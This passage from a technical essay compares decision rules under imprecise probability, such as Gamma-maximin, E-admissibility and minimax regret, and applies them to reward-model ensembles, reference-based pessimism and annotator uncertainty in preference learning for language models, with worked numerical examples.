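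R(f) = max over P of [ max over g of E_P(g) − E_P(f) ],

and the rule picks the response with the smallest R(f). At p = 0.3 the best available expected reward is 7, and at p = 0.8 it is 8. Direct can fall short by 4, Cautious by 6, Flawed direct by 5 and Mixed by 3.5, so the rule picks Mixed. (Measuring the shortfall under each reward function separately, instead of under each distribution, would give other numbers.)

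Minimax regret and Gamma-maximin agree here, but they can disagree sharply. In an example of Bradley's, a coin has an unknown bias that could be anything from always tails to always heads. One bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays 1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a small bonus, say 0.01, whatever happens. Depending on the bias, the first bet's expected value ranges from 0 to 1 and the second's from 0.01 to 1.01, so Gamma-maximin, Gamma-maximax and the Hurwicz rule all pick the second. But if the coin lands heads 77% of the time, the first bet is worth 0.69 more. Minimax regret picks the first bet, because its expected value is never more than 0.01 below the second's.

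Maximality and E-admissibility permit both bets, and only minimax regret picks the first, whose largest possible shortfall is 0.01. The same situation could arise with a reward model if one response is slightly safer in the worst case but much worse in almost every other case.

### How the rules fit together

Some of these rules are strictly more selective than others. Troffaes proves that

Gamma-maximax ⊆ E-admissible ⊆ maximal ⊆ undominated by intervals,

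where each name stands for the set of responses that the rule permits, and that every Gamma-maximin choice is maximal. The proofs are short.

- Suppose f has the highest upper expectation, and let P be the member under which f reaches it. Any alternative g has E_P(g) ≤ U(g) ≤ U(f) = E_P(f), so f is best under P and is therefore E-admissible.
- If f is best under some member, no alternative beats it under that member. So no alternative beats it under every member, and f is maximal.
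- If interval dominance rejects f, then U(f) < L(g) for some g, and g beats f under every member. So maximality rejects f too.
- If g beats f under every member, then g has a higher lower expectation, a higher upper expectation and a smaller maximum regret. So Gamma-maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret never pick a response that maximality rejects.

The last argument assumes that the credal set includes its boundary. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare a certain 0.4 with a bet that pays 1 in one of two states and nothing in the other. If the credal set contains probabilities for the winning state that are arbitrarily close to 0.4 but all above it, the bet has a higher expected value under every member. Gamma-maximin still ranks the two options equally, because the greatest lower bound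 on the bet's expected value is 0.4. This matters more for theorems than for a training run, where rounding makes the boundary imprecise.

The inclusions help with computation. If linear inequalities describe the credal set, finding a lower or upper expectation means minimising or maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which is a linear program. Standard software solves each program quickly, but the number of programs grows with the number of responses k.

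| Rule | Linear programs for k responses | For k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin or Gamma-maximax | k | 1,000 |
| Interval dominance | 2k − 1 | 1,999 |
| Maximality | k² − k | 999,000 |
| E-admissibility | k, each with k extra constraints | 1,000 larger ones |

The counts for the first two rows come from *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2021), and those for the other two come from Troffaes. Nakharutai and colleagues also speed up the calculations for the first two rows by reusing starting points and stopping once the answer is clear. In their simulations, these changes outperformed the standard algorithms except when the description of the credal set was much larger than the numbers of options and outcomes.

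Because the rules are nested, a rule that needs little computation can narrow the options before one that needs more. Troffaes suggests first using interval dominance to discard clearly inferior options, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal options and then testing only those for E-admissibility.

An ensemble of reward models makes most of these calculations easier. The lower and upper expectations are the smallest and largest expectations among the members, and maximality only requires comparing pairs of responses under each member. E-admissibility still needs a linear program if the credal set includes mixtures of the members. Suppose the ensemble has two members, at p = 0.3 and p = 0.8, and that Mixed earns 5.5 instead of 4.5. Cautious is best under the first member and Direct under the second, but Mixed is best for every p between 0.45 and 0.55.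 A developer who checked only which response is best under each member would wrongly reject Mixed.

These counts apply when the policy chooses from a shortlist of candidates, since a language model could write far too many responses to list. During training, a developer instead adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps. Gamma-maximin has a practical advantage there, because each step needs only the member of the set that currently gives the policy its lowest expected reward.

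### What changes when the policy samples

So far, the policy has had to choose one response and stick to it. But a language model's policy is a probability distribution over responses, and it usually answers by sampling. Mixtures of responses are therefore options too. A policy that gives Direct with probability q and Cautious otherwise has an expected reward of

10pq + 10(1 − p)(1 − q).

At q = 0.5 the expectation is 5 for every p. Tossing a fair coin between Direct and Cautious therefore has a higher expectation than Mixed under every probability in the set, so maximality now rejects Mixed. Gamma-maximin now selects the fair coin, because every other mixture has a lower expectation below 5.

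Minimax regret selects a slightly different mixture. The policy's shortfall is 6(1 − q) at p = 0.8 and 4q at p = 0.3. Raising q reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.6. Giving Direct 60% of the time and Cautious 40% limits the maximum regret to 2.4, compared with 3.5 for Mixed. The mixture favours Direct because the range from 0.3 to 0.8 extends further above 0.5 than below it.

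| Rule | Policy must give one fixed response | Policy may sample |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | All four | Every policy with an upper expectation of at least 5 |
| Maximality | Direct, Cautious or Mixed | Every mixture of Direct and Cautious |
| E-admissibility | Direct or Cautious | Every mixture of Direct and Cautious |
| Gamma-maximin | Mixed | Direct 50%, Cautious 50% |
| Gamma-maximax | Direct | Direct |
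| Hurwicz | Direct if α is below 0.7, Mixed if above | Direct if α is below 0.6, the 50/50 mixture if above |
| Minimax regret | Mixed | Direct 60%, Cautious 40% |

Maximality and E-admissibility now permit exactly the same policies. Walley proved that this always happens when the options include all their mixtures and the credal set is convex and includes its edges, and Schervish and colleagues extend the result to some sets that leave the edges out. With a finite list of responses, it follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose maximality permits a policy f. Then for every policy π, some member gives π no more than it gives f, which means

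max over π of min over P of [ E_P(π) − E_P(f) ] ≤ 0.

The expression in brackets is linear in π and linear in P, and both range over convex sets. The minimax theorem says that in this case we can swap the maximum and the minimum without changing the value:

min over P of max over π of [ E_P(π) − E_P(f) ] ≤ 0.

So there is one member P under which no policy at all does better than f, and f is E-admissible.

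Gamma-maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret pick only maximal options, so they must pick E-admissible ones when the policy can sample. In the example, the 50/50 and 60/40 mixtures are both best at p = 0.5, tied with every other mixture of Direct and Cautious. The complaint that Gamma-maximin picks an option that isn't best under any probability in the set therefore doesn't apply to such a policy.

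Gamma-maximin and E-admissibility can conflict when the credal set is not convex. Suppose the set contains only the two members of an ensemble, p = 0.3 and p = 0.8. The 50/50 mixture of responses earns 5 under both, and it is still the Gamma-maximin choice. But the best policy at p = 0.3 earns 7 and the best policy at p = 0.8 earns 8, so E-admissibility rejects the mixture because it is best under neither. A developer who leaves mixtures of models out of the set, for instance to preserve the models' agreement about independence, can therefore bring back the conflict between the rules.

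Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, resists relying on mixtures. He argues that decision problems in which every mixture is available are the exception, and that if mixtures were always available, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. This fairly describes most human decisions, but every mixture is normally available to a policy in training, because training changes the probabilities of its responses.

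A deployed language model may not sample its responses, because developers can set it to favour its most probable output instead. In the example, a policy trained to the 60/40 mixture would then always answer with Direct. Its lower expectation would fall from 4.6 to 3, which is worse than Mixed. A developer who wants the protection of a mixture has to keep sampling from it.

The guarantee of 5 is also an average over the policy's random choices. Each person who asks about yoghurt gets a response worth 10 or 0 to them, whereas Mixed gives everyone 4.5. If it's important that nobody gets a useless answer, the rewards should reflect that, for example by making a useless answer worth less than 0.

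Adding a KL penalty makes E-admissibility more informative. Without the penalty, E-admissibility permits anything from 0% to 100% Direct in the table, because all those mixtures tie at p = 0.5. Suppose the reference policy gives Direct and Cautious equally often and never gives the other two, and let β = 2, which on this ten-point scale is comparable to 0.2 in the café example. Each probability in the set then has exactly one best policy, which gives Direct with probability σ(10p − 5). This rises from 12% at p = 0.3 to 95% at p = 0.8, and E-admissibility permits only the policies in that range. Maximality still permits the same policies as E-admissibility, because a more general minimax theorem covers the curved penalty. Gamma-maximin still picks 50% Direct.

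### The case for E-admissibility

Levi argues that someone undecided between distributions may judge options by any distribution they haven't ruled out, but no others. They therefore have no basis for choosing an option that none of the remaining distributions ranks first. He compares this to belief, where we should never judge a proposition true if we have ruled it out as impossible.

He adds an example against maximality, with two gambles on an event whose probability could be anything. The first wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't. The second wins $55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $45 if it does. Refusing both is worth nothing. Whatever the probability, one of the gambles has an expected value of at least $5, so refusing is never best. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, both have an expected value of −$5 at a probability of 50%, so refusing is best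 there. E-admissibility therefore rules out refusing in the first case and permits it in the second, but maximality permits all three options in both. Maximality checks only whether one option beats another under every member of the set, and ignores how far ahead the alternatives are.

In the yoghurt example, E-admissibility likewise rejects Mixed when its reward is 4.5 and permits it when its reward is 5.5. Maximality permits Mixed at both rewards, as long as the policy cannot sample.

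Bradley criticizes E-admissibility because whether an option is E-admissible can depend on which other options are available. If the policy must choose between Direct and Mixed, both are E-admissible, and both are also E-admissible if the choice is between Cautious and Mixed. When all three are available, Mixed is no longer E-admissible. Levi accepts this. In his view, choosing an E-admissible option doesn't mean judging it better than the others, so the pairwise choices imply no ranking that the three-way choice could contradict. Bradley prefers maximality as a minimum standard, while admitting that it permits too much.

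Sampling removes most of this dispute for language models, but the dispute returns wherever software compares finished responses two at a time. A tournament that eliminates a response only when its opponent beats it under every member would never eliminate Mixed, and no series of such comparisons could reproduce E-admissibility.

Teddy Seidenfeld's case is mainly against Gamma-maximin. He, Schervish and their colleagues point out that it violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is preferred. Bradley gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. Bet c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails. Bet d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. Gamma-maximin picks d, which guarantees at least £2. Now somebody rolls a fair die first. If it lands odd, the chosen bet goes ahead. If it lands even, the chooser gets £6 on tails and nothing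 on heads, whichever bet they chose. The choice still matters only when the die lands odd, but the lower expectations are now £3 for c and £1 for d, so Gamma-maximin picks c.

A defender of Gamma-maximin can answer that the £6 on tails is a hedge against the outcome in which c pays nothing, so c is safer as part of the package. This is reasonable if the chooser cares about the package as a whole and commits to one bet before the die lands. It's much weaker if they can choose again after it lands, when the hedge is no longer relevant. Seidenfeld therefore concentrates his criticism on sequences of decisions, where a chooser who violates independence will sometimes pay to avoid free information. E-admissibility respects independence in this example, since c is best when heads is more likely and d is best when tails is more likely, with or without the die.

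### The case for Gamma-maximin

The most practical argument for Gamma-maximin is its guarantee that, if the true distribution is in the credal set, the policy's expected reward is at least its lower expectation. For the 50/50 mixture, that is 5. E-admissibility also permits always answering with Direct, which could have an expected reward of only 3. A developer may well prefer the guarantee when the harm from a bad answer outweighs the benefit of a good one and the reward scale doesn't fully capture that.

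Schervish and colleagues note that gamma-maximin also ranks policies the same way whichever alternatives are available. Minimax regret's ranking can change when an alternative is removed. Among single responses, it picks Mixed from the full list but Direct if Cautious is removed, because Mixed can still fall short by 3.5 while Direct can now fall short by only 1.5. That is awkward for a language model, whose list of possible responses depends partly on how thoroughly someone searched.

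Troffaes explains the rule as a game in which an opponent picks the member of the set that is worst for the chooser. This is too pessimistic for most decisions, which involve no such opponent. It seems more accurate for a policy in training, because optimisation favours responses that score highly by mistake. That is a reason for some form of caution, but it doesn't show that using the worst member of one particular credal set gives the right amount.

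The guarantee also depends heavily on the set's boundaries. Gamma-maximin evaluates each option only by the member that is worst for it, even if the evidence barely supports that member, and Bradley's ten-toss bet shows how a tiny advantage in the worst case can outweigh a large disadvantage elsewhere. Troffaes adds that the rule usually picks a single option even when nothing is known about the probabilities. By contrast, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility permit fewer options as the set shrinks, so the number of remaining options gives some indication of how far the evidence narrows the choice. A developer who saw only the Gamma-maximin policy would not know whether it was the one reasonable choice or one of many.

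For a single decision with sampling and a convex set of probabilities, the Gamma-maximin policy is also E-admissible, so the same policy meets Levi's requirement and has the best guarantee. Seidenfeld's objection about sequences of decisions remains.

### When several responses remain

Bradley distinguishes two ways to interpret the set of options that a rule leaves. On the strong reading they are all equally good, and on the weak reading the rule just gives no decisive reason to reject any of them. A vegetarian who crosses the meat dishes off a menu has not judged the remaining dishes equally tasty. E-admissibility and maximality support only the weak reading, so a developer who lets the policy choose at random among the remaining responses needs a further reason for doing so.

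One solution is to apply a second rule. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* describes Levi's version, which uses risk or security to break ties among the rationally permissible options. In practice this often means choosing the E-admissible option with the highest lower expectation. In the yoghurt example with single responses, Direct and Cautious are both E-admissible, and the second rule selects Direct because its lower expectation is 3, compared with 2 for Cautious.

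Bradley shows that such a combination can give strange results, and it does here. If only Direct and Mixed are available, both are E-admissible and the second step picks Mixed. If Cautious is added, Mixed is no longer E-admissible, so the policy switches to Direct, even though it never gives Cautious. Under minimax regret, adding Cautious switches the policy from Direct to Mixed. Levi's combination avoids the problem if the policy can sample and the set is convex, because it then picks the same policy as Gamma-maximin.

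Another solution is for the policy to keep its default response unless some alternative is better under every member. If the default is Flawed direct, the policy switches to Direct, a guaranteed improvement of one point. If the default is Cautious, the policy keeps it, because it is the best response at p = 0.3. This rule therefore prevents changes that the evidence doesn't clearly support, but it also preserves any fault on which the members disagree. It suits a developer who already has good reason to trust the reference policy.

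Suppose a fifth response asks whether the person would like a quick answer or the details, and then gives the right one. If the delay lowers the score by one point, asking scores 9 in either case. This is higher than the upper expectation of every other response, so all seven rules select asking. They still do for any penalty below 2 points. Between 2 and 5 points the rules disagree. With a penalty of 3, for example, Gamma-maximin selects asking and Gamma-maximax selects Direct. Above 5 points, sampling Direct and Cautious equally is better than asking under every member of the set, so no rule permits asking. These thresholds assume that people know what they want and say so.

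During training, the developer can ask annotators instead. Prompts with several E-admissible responses are good candidates for more comparisons, since more votes could change what the policy should do. More votes help only if the range for p comes from having too few of them. If the range comes from real differences between people who ask about yoghurt, it is better to ask each person.

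## Does it matter that comparisons reveal only differences in reward?

The yoghurt example scored every response out of ten, and a score of 4.5 meant the same thing whether people wanted directness or caution. Gamma-maximin relies on a common scale like this, which human comparisons do not supply. It compares the responses' lowest rewards across the credal set, and these can come from a different member for each response.

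### An offset that votes cannot reveal

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. If we add a constant c to every reward for a prompt, we get

σ((r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

so no predicted comparison changes, and neither does the fit to any set of votes. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) concludes that we can aim to learn only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt.

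With a single reward function, this doesn't matter, because the constant offset that comparisons can't reveal shifts every response's reward equally and cancels in the formula for the optimal policy. Averaging an ensemble is also safe, since each member's offset adds the same amount to every response's average. But a worst case over a set of reward functions depends on these unknown offsets, because they can differ between members.

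Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, x and y, and the credal set contains two reward functions.

| | r₁ | r₂ | Lowest reward | r₂ plus 5 | New lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response x | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Response y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Gamma-maximin picks y at first and x after 5 is added to r₂, even though r₂ predicts in both cases that 27% of people prefer x. Minimax regret picks x both times. Response x falls short of the best reward by 0 under r₁ and by 1 under r₂, while y falls short by 2 under r₁ and by 0 under r₂. Adding 5 to r₂ raises every response's reward equally, so these shortfalls stay the same.

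Letting the policy mix the responses doesn't solve the problem, because it always gives y before the change and x after it. As the offset increases from 0 to 3, the mixture that Gamma-maximin selects shifts gradually from all y to all x, with an even split at 1.5.

Gamma-maximax, the Hurwicz rule and interval dominance have the same weakness. Maximality, E-admissibility and minimax regret don't, because they compare responses only under the same member of the set. In the yoghurt example, adding 5 to every reward in the case where people want caution would switch Gamma-maximin from Mixed to Direct, so its choice of Mixed depended on an assumption that comparisons can't support.

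Real ensembles face this problem too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and the median across an ensemble "meaningless" if its members have different offsets. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports how much ten independently trained reward models varied in the score they gave the same response. The median variance was above 3.81 in every dataset, which is a standard deviation of nearly 2. Offsets could explain some of that variance, so the paper also measures the variance of the difference between the scores of the accepted and rejected responses. This would be zero if the models differed only by offsets. It wasn't, so the models also disagreed about what people prefer. A rule that penalises the variance of raw scores penalises both this disagreement and any differences in offset.

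### Measuring reward against a reference

The usual repair is to subtract the reward of some reference response or policy under each reward function, so that the offset cancels. A policy's score becomes

min over r of [ E_π(r) − E_ref(r) ],

where E_π(r) is the policy's expected reward under r and E_ref(r) is the reference's. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm on this score. They apply it to the relative-likelihood set described earlier and choose the policy with the highest score.

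With this subtraction, the reference always scores 0, so if the policy can copy the reference, the highest score is at least 0. If the true reward function is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons as the reference, which ensures that the policy does no worse than the data. *MAHALO* (2023), which studies learning from recorded behaviour, compares pessimism with and without the subtraction. The version without it lost the guarantee of improvement and was more sensitive to its settings.

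The choice of reference still matters. With y as the reference, x scores 2 under r₁ and −1 under r₂, while y scores 0 under both, so Gamma-maximin picks y. With the average reward of x and y as the reference, x scores 1 and −0.5 while y scores −1 and 0.5, so the rule picks x. More generally, the rule picks x if the reference policy gives x more than a third of the time.

If the policy can sample between x and y, the choice between them depends entirely on the reference policy. Any shift towards x loses reward under r₂ and any shift towards y loses reward under r₁, so only the reference policy has a score of 0. Gamma-maximin would still remove a third response that both functions rated below x and y, but where the two functions disagree, it keeps the reference policy's behaviour.

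*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows why some reference is necessary. In the paper's setting, each response has a list of numbers called features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Comparing a response with features (1, 1) to one with features (1, 0) reveals only the weight on the second feature, because the weight on the first adds the same amount to both rewards. Without a reference, the error in the first response's reward can be arbitrarily large. Using the second response as the reference, by subtracting its features, keeps the error bounded.

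Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a reference, and say that subtracting a constant vector leaves the policy unchanged. That is true for a single reward function, but under their pessimistic score the choice of reference can change the policy. Suppose the first response's estimated reward is 0.5 higher than the second's, with a possible error of 1 in either direction. If the second response is the reference, the first scores −0.5 and the second 0, so the rule picks the second. If the first is the reference, it scores 0 and the second scores −1.5, so the rule picks the first.

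Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four responses, a developer who avoids all this by trusting the best-fitting reward function gets a policy with an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it learns from. The shortfall of their pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

For rules that need only the minimum or median of an ensemble, Eisenstein and colleagues use a simpler fix. They train each reward model with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls the pair's average reward towards zero, in effect making that average the reference point. The penalty applies only to training pairs, so the offsets for new prompts depend on how well each model generalises. Eisenstein and colleagues add that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether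 a summary is factual, don't need this adjustment.

### Minimax regret over reward functions

Minimax regret doesn't require anyone to choose a reference. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies it to sequences of decisions whose rewards are only partly known. A Markov decision process describes such a task by its states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states and the reward for each action in each state. The paper represents a policy by a list f of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. If r is the matching list of rewards, the policy's total expected reward is r·f, the sum of each frequency times its reward. When a language model answers a single prompt, f is its list of response probabilities.

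They define minimax regret in three stages:

R(f, r) = max over g of [ r·g − r·f ]

MR(f) = max over r of R(f, r)

MMR = min over f of MR(f)

Here g can be any available policy. This definition is the same as the earlier one, with reward functions in place of probability distributions. In the example, the maximum regret MR is 1 for x and 2 for y. If the policy can choose at random, giving x two thirds of the time and y otherwise reduces the maximum regret to 2/3.

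Regan and Boutilier argue that Gamma-maximin, which they call maximin, leads to conservative policies. It concentrates on reward functions under which every policy scores badly, even if no policy could do better there. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would do better under that function.

Minimax regret is equivalent to Gamma-maximin after subtracting the best available reward from each reward function. The table compares this with the other choices.

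| What we subtract from each reward function | Lowest score of x | Lowest score of y | Single response picked | Share of x if the policy can sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | y | 0% |
| Nothing, after adding 5 to r₂ | 3 | 1 | x | 100% |
| Reward of y | −1 | 0 | y | 0% |
| Average of x and y | −0.5 | −1 | x | 50% |
| Best available reward (minimax regret) | −1 | −2 | x | 67% |

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives another argument for minimax regret, for training across many environments. Suppose every success has regret below some threshold, every avoidable failure has regret above it, and one policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's maximum regret is below the threshold. The minimax-regret policy's maximum regret can be no higher, so that policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. The same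 argument works with reward functions in place of environments. A test of whether code runs might separate success from failure this cleanly, but preferences about prose seldom do.

Computing minimax regret is harder than computing Gamma-maximin. Regan and Boutilier start with a short list of reward functions and rival policies, find the best policy against that list, then search for the reward function and rival that give this policy the most regret. They add this pair to the list and repeat until no new pair increases the regret. The search is exact only for small problems. An approximation gave average errors well under 10% in their tests.

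Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use neural networks for a similar search, but they learn from demonstrations instead of comparisons. They train one policy to minimise regret and a second, the antagonist, to stand in for the best policy under the current reward function. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts the reward function to widen the gap between the two.

### Choosing questions for people

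Regret can also guide the choice of questions. Regan and Boutilier ask yes-or-no questions of the form "is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the possible range, so that either answer halves it. One strategy asks about the reward with the widest range. The other multiplies the width of each range by how often the minimax-regret policy or its strongest rival takes that action, so a reward that affects neither policy isn't worth asking about, however uncertain it is.

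They tested both strategies on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated answers. The second strategy reduced maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. It did so while the ranges still had 68% of their original total width, whereas asking about the widest range had cut them to 16%. Choosing policies and questions by regret even gave better worst-case rewards than choosing them by Gamma-maximin, except in the early stages.

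A larger problem, allocating computing resources to servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. The questions chosen with Gamma-maximin covered 68%.

Questions about individual rewards don't suit a reward model trained on comparisons. A natural equivalent is to ask people to compare the response that the current policy favours with the one its strongest rival favours. In the example, these are x and y. If two people both pick x, the relative likelihood of r₂ falls to 0.09. A credal set with α = 0.15 would then exclude r₂, and the regret of x would be zero.

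*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that adaptive comparisons are practical with real people, although its method shrinks the set of possible weights directly instead of minimising regret. Participants compared the overall outcomes of allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and results after transplants, and each needed about 40 questions. The resulting policy achieved 95% of the best result possible with hindsight, measured by the participants' combined preferences, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

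### Where regret runs into trouble

Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change regret, but rescaling the function does. Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that a policy with a regret of 1 under a reward function R has a regret of 10 under 10R, although both functions rank all policies the same way. In the example, multiplying r₂ by 3 raises the regret of x from 1 to 3, and the minimax-regret choice changes to y.

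Comparisons provide some protection here, because the Bradley-Terry model uses the size of a difference as well as its sign. The rescaled r₂ predicts that 5% of people prefer x, down from 27%, so votes could distinguish the two. But this assumes that everyone chooses equally consistently. Zhu and colleagues mention a temperature, a number that divides all the rewards, and set it to 1. With a temperature of 3, the rescaled function would predict 27% again. If one group of annotators clicks hastily, its votes will be closer to an even split and its learned rewards smaller. Minimax regret will then give that group's preferences less weight, even if the group cares just as much about the answers.

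Turner proposes proportional regret, which divides a policy's shortfall by the gap between the best and worst attainable values. Offsets and positive rescaling don't affect it, but the worst available response does. If x and y are the only responses, each falls short by the whole gap under one function, so they tie. If we add a terrible response that scores −7 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, y falls short by only a fifth of the gap under r₁, so the rule picks y. A language model can always produce something terrible, so a developer would have to decide how terrible a response to include.

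Proportional regret also shows what happens when the set is too large. The best and worst policies swap places between R and −R, so a policy's proportional regrets under the two always add up to 1. For example, a policy with a proportional regret of 0.2 under R has 0.8 under −R. If the set contains a reward function and its opposite, every policy therefore has a worst-case proportional regret of at least one half. Turner shows that this bound holds for any set containing all the reward functions with values in some interval, as long as the policy has a meaningful choice to make. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives a similar bound for inferring rewards from human behaviour without assumptions about how the two are related. Zhou and Li likewise limit the size of their set because no policy can do well under every possible reward function.

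The set doesn't have to be large for this to happen. With only two responses, any two reward functions that rank them differently are opposites after rescaling and shifting, so the bound already applies to r₁ and r₂. A reward model's votes will rule out many opposites on familiar prompts, but may not rule them out on prompts unlike any that people have judged.

Later correction can limit the agent's regret. Turner considers a supervisor who can switch the agent to the best policy after t steps, and an agent that can always return to its starting point within k more. The agent's proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the discount factor per step. If γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10, the bound is about 10%. It does not cover mistakes that the agent cannot undo.

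Finally, regret depends on which responses are available, as removing Cautious from the yoghurt example showed. This is a particular concern when reward models make mistakes. Suppose a search finds a third response, z, which r₁ correctly scores at −1 and r₂ mistakenly scores at 4. The regret of x under r₂ rises from 1 to 4, and among single responses minimax regret now picks y, even though the scores of x and y haven't changed. If the policy can sample, it gives x and z half the time each.

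Gamma-maximin with the average of x and y as a fixed reference is less sensitive. It still picks x among single responses, because the scores of x and y don't depend on z. But if the policy can sample, it gives z 19% of the time, because z appears to offer a large gain under r₂ that offsets the loss from x.

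## Can more preference data leave the model less certain?

More preference data can leave the model less certain, although it has helped in the examples so far. Votes drew the two members of the café set together, and in the last example two votes excluded a reward function. But an observation can also widen the range of probabilities for a question. Sometimes every possible observation would widen it, which statisticians call dilation. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld reported an early example to I. J. Good, who mentioned it in print in 1974.

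Write L(E) and U(E) for the lowest and highest probability of an event E across the credal set, and L(E | H) and U(E | H) for the same two numbers after every member has been updated on an observation H. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, consider a list of possible observations, exactly one of which will occur. The list dilates E if, for every H on it,

L(E | H) < L(E) ≤ U(E) < U(E | H).

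This can't happen with a single distribution, because its current probability for E equals the expected value of its later probability. If one possible observation would raise the probability, another must lower it.

### The painted coin

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Roger White. An observer has no evidence about whether a statement X is true. Someone who knows paints over both sides of a fair coin so that the observer can't tell heads from tails, then writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up. How likely should the observer think it is that the coin landed heads?

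Let x be the probability that X is true. The coin can show "X" in two ways: X is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability x/2, or X is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so

P(heads | "X" is up) = (x/2) / (1/2) = x.

If "not X" is up, the probability of heads is 1 − x. The observer's credal set contains every value of x from 0 to 1, so whichever side is up, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 before looking to a range from 0 to 1 after looking.

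### An annotator of unknown accuracy

Philosophers illustrate dilation with coins, and this example with preference labels is not theirs. Suppose a developer has two answers to a maths question and knows that exactly one is correct, but not which. A script shuffles them and names them A and B, so the probability that A is correct is exactly 1/2. An annotator then picks the answer they believe is correct. They are right with probability t, whether the correct answer is A or B, and the developer knows only that t lies between 0.4 and 0.9. (People can do worse than chance when the wrong answer is more persuasive.) The credal set has one member for each value of t.

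If the annotator picks A, Bayes' rule gives

P(A is correct | picks A) = 0.5t / (0.5t + 0.5(1 − t)) = t.

If they pick B, the probability that A is correct is 1 − t. The range is 0.4 to 0.9 after one label and 0.1 to 0.6 after the other. Both ranges contain 1/2, so either label dilates a probability that was exact. The lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 if A is correct falls from 0.5 before the label to 0.4 or 0.1 after it. This drop can upset a plan made in advance and can even lead a cautious policy to avoid seeing the label.

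Dilation occurs here only if t could be on either side of 1/2. The label "A" multiplies the odds that A is correct by t/(1 − t), which is above 1 when t is above 1/2 and below 1 when t is below it. If every possible t is above 1/2, the label "A" raises the probability that A is correct under every member of the set, and the label "B" lowers it. This holds for any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

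| Annotator's accuracy | A is correct, after label "A" | A is correct, after label "B" | Dilation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 90% | 40% to 90% | 10% to 60% | Yes |
| 50% to 90% | 50% to 90% | 10% to 50% | No, but only just |
| 60% to 93% | 60% to 93% | 7% to 40% | No |
| Exactly 50% | 50% | 50% | No |

More labels can widen the model's range of probabilities. Suppose ten annotators share the same unknown accuracy t, between 0.4 and 0.9, make their mistakes independently, and all pick A. If t = 0.9, A is almost certainly correct. If t = 0.4, the odds that A is correct are (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or a probability of about 2%. One label gave a range from 40% to 90%, but ten unanimous labels give a range from 2% to nearly 100%. A developer who sent the prompts with the widest ranges back to the same annotators would widen those ranges further.

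The money is better spent on test questions, which are comparisons whose answers the developer already knows. If an annotator gets seven out of ten right, the relative-likelihood method with α = 0.15 gives an accuracy range of 40% to 91%, which is roughly the range we started with. If they get nine of the next ten right, the range narrows to 60% to 93%, and the dilation disappears. Ten unanimous labels from annotators in this range would put the probability that A is correct at 98% or more.

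This only works if annotators are about as accurate on the real comparisons as on the test questions. Someone who reliably spots arithmetic errors may still accept a confidently written proof with a subtle gap. It also requires questions with known answers, and there are few of those for tone or style.

Averaging over the possible accuracies avoids the problem without any test questions. If every accuracy between 40% and 90% is equally likely, the probability that A is correct is 65% after one label for A and 99% after ten unanimous ones. These numbers are sensible, but they depend on an assumed distribution of accuracy that the developer has no evidence for.

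Dilation also complicates the claim that a wide range indicates little evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on imprecise probabilities concedes that a range can be narrow without much evidence. The painted coin and the shuffled answers both start at exactly 1/2 because of symmetry. A developer who treats the width of a range as a measure of missing data would wrongly conclude, when a new label widens the range, that the label had removed data.

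### Is the evidence irrelevant?

White considers dilation a serious defect. If the observer knows nothing about X, seeing "X" land face up seems to reveal nothing about whether the coin landed heads, so the probability of heads should stay at 1/2.

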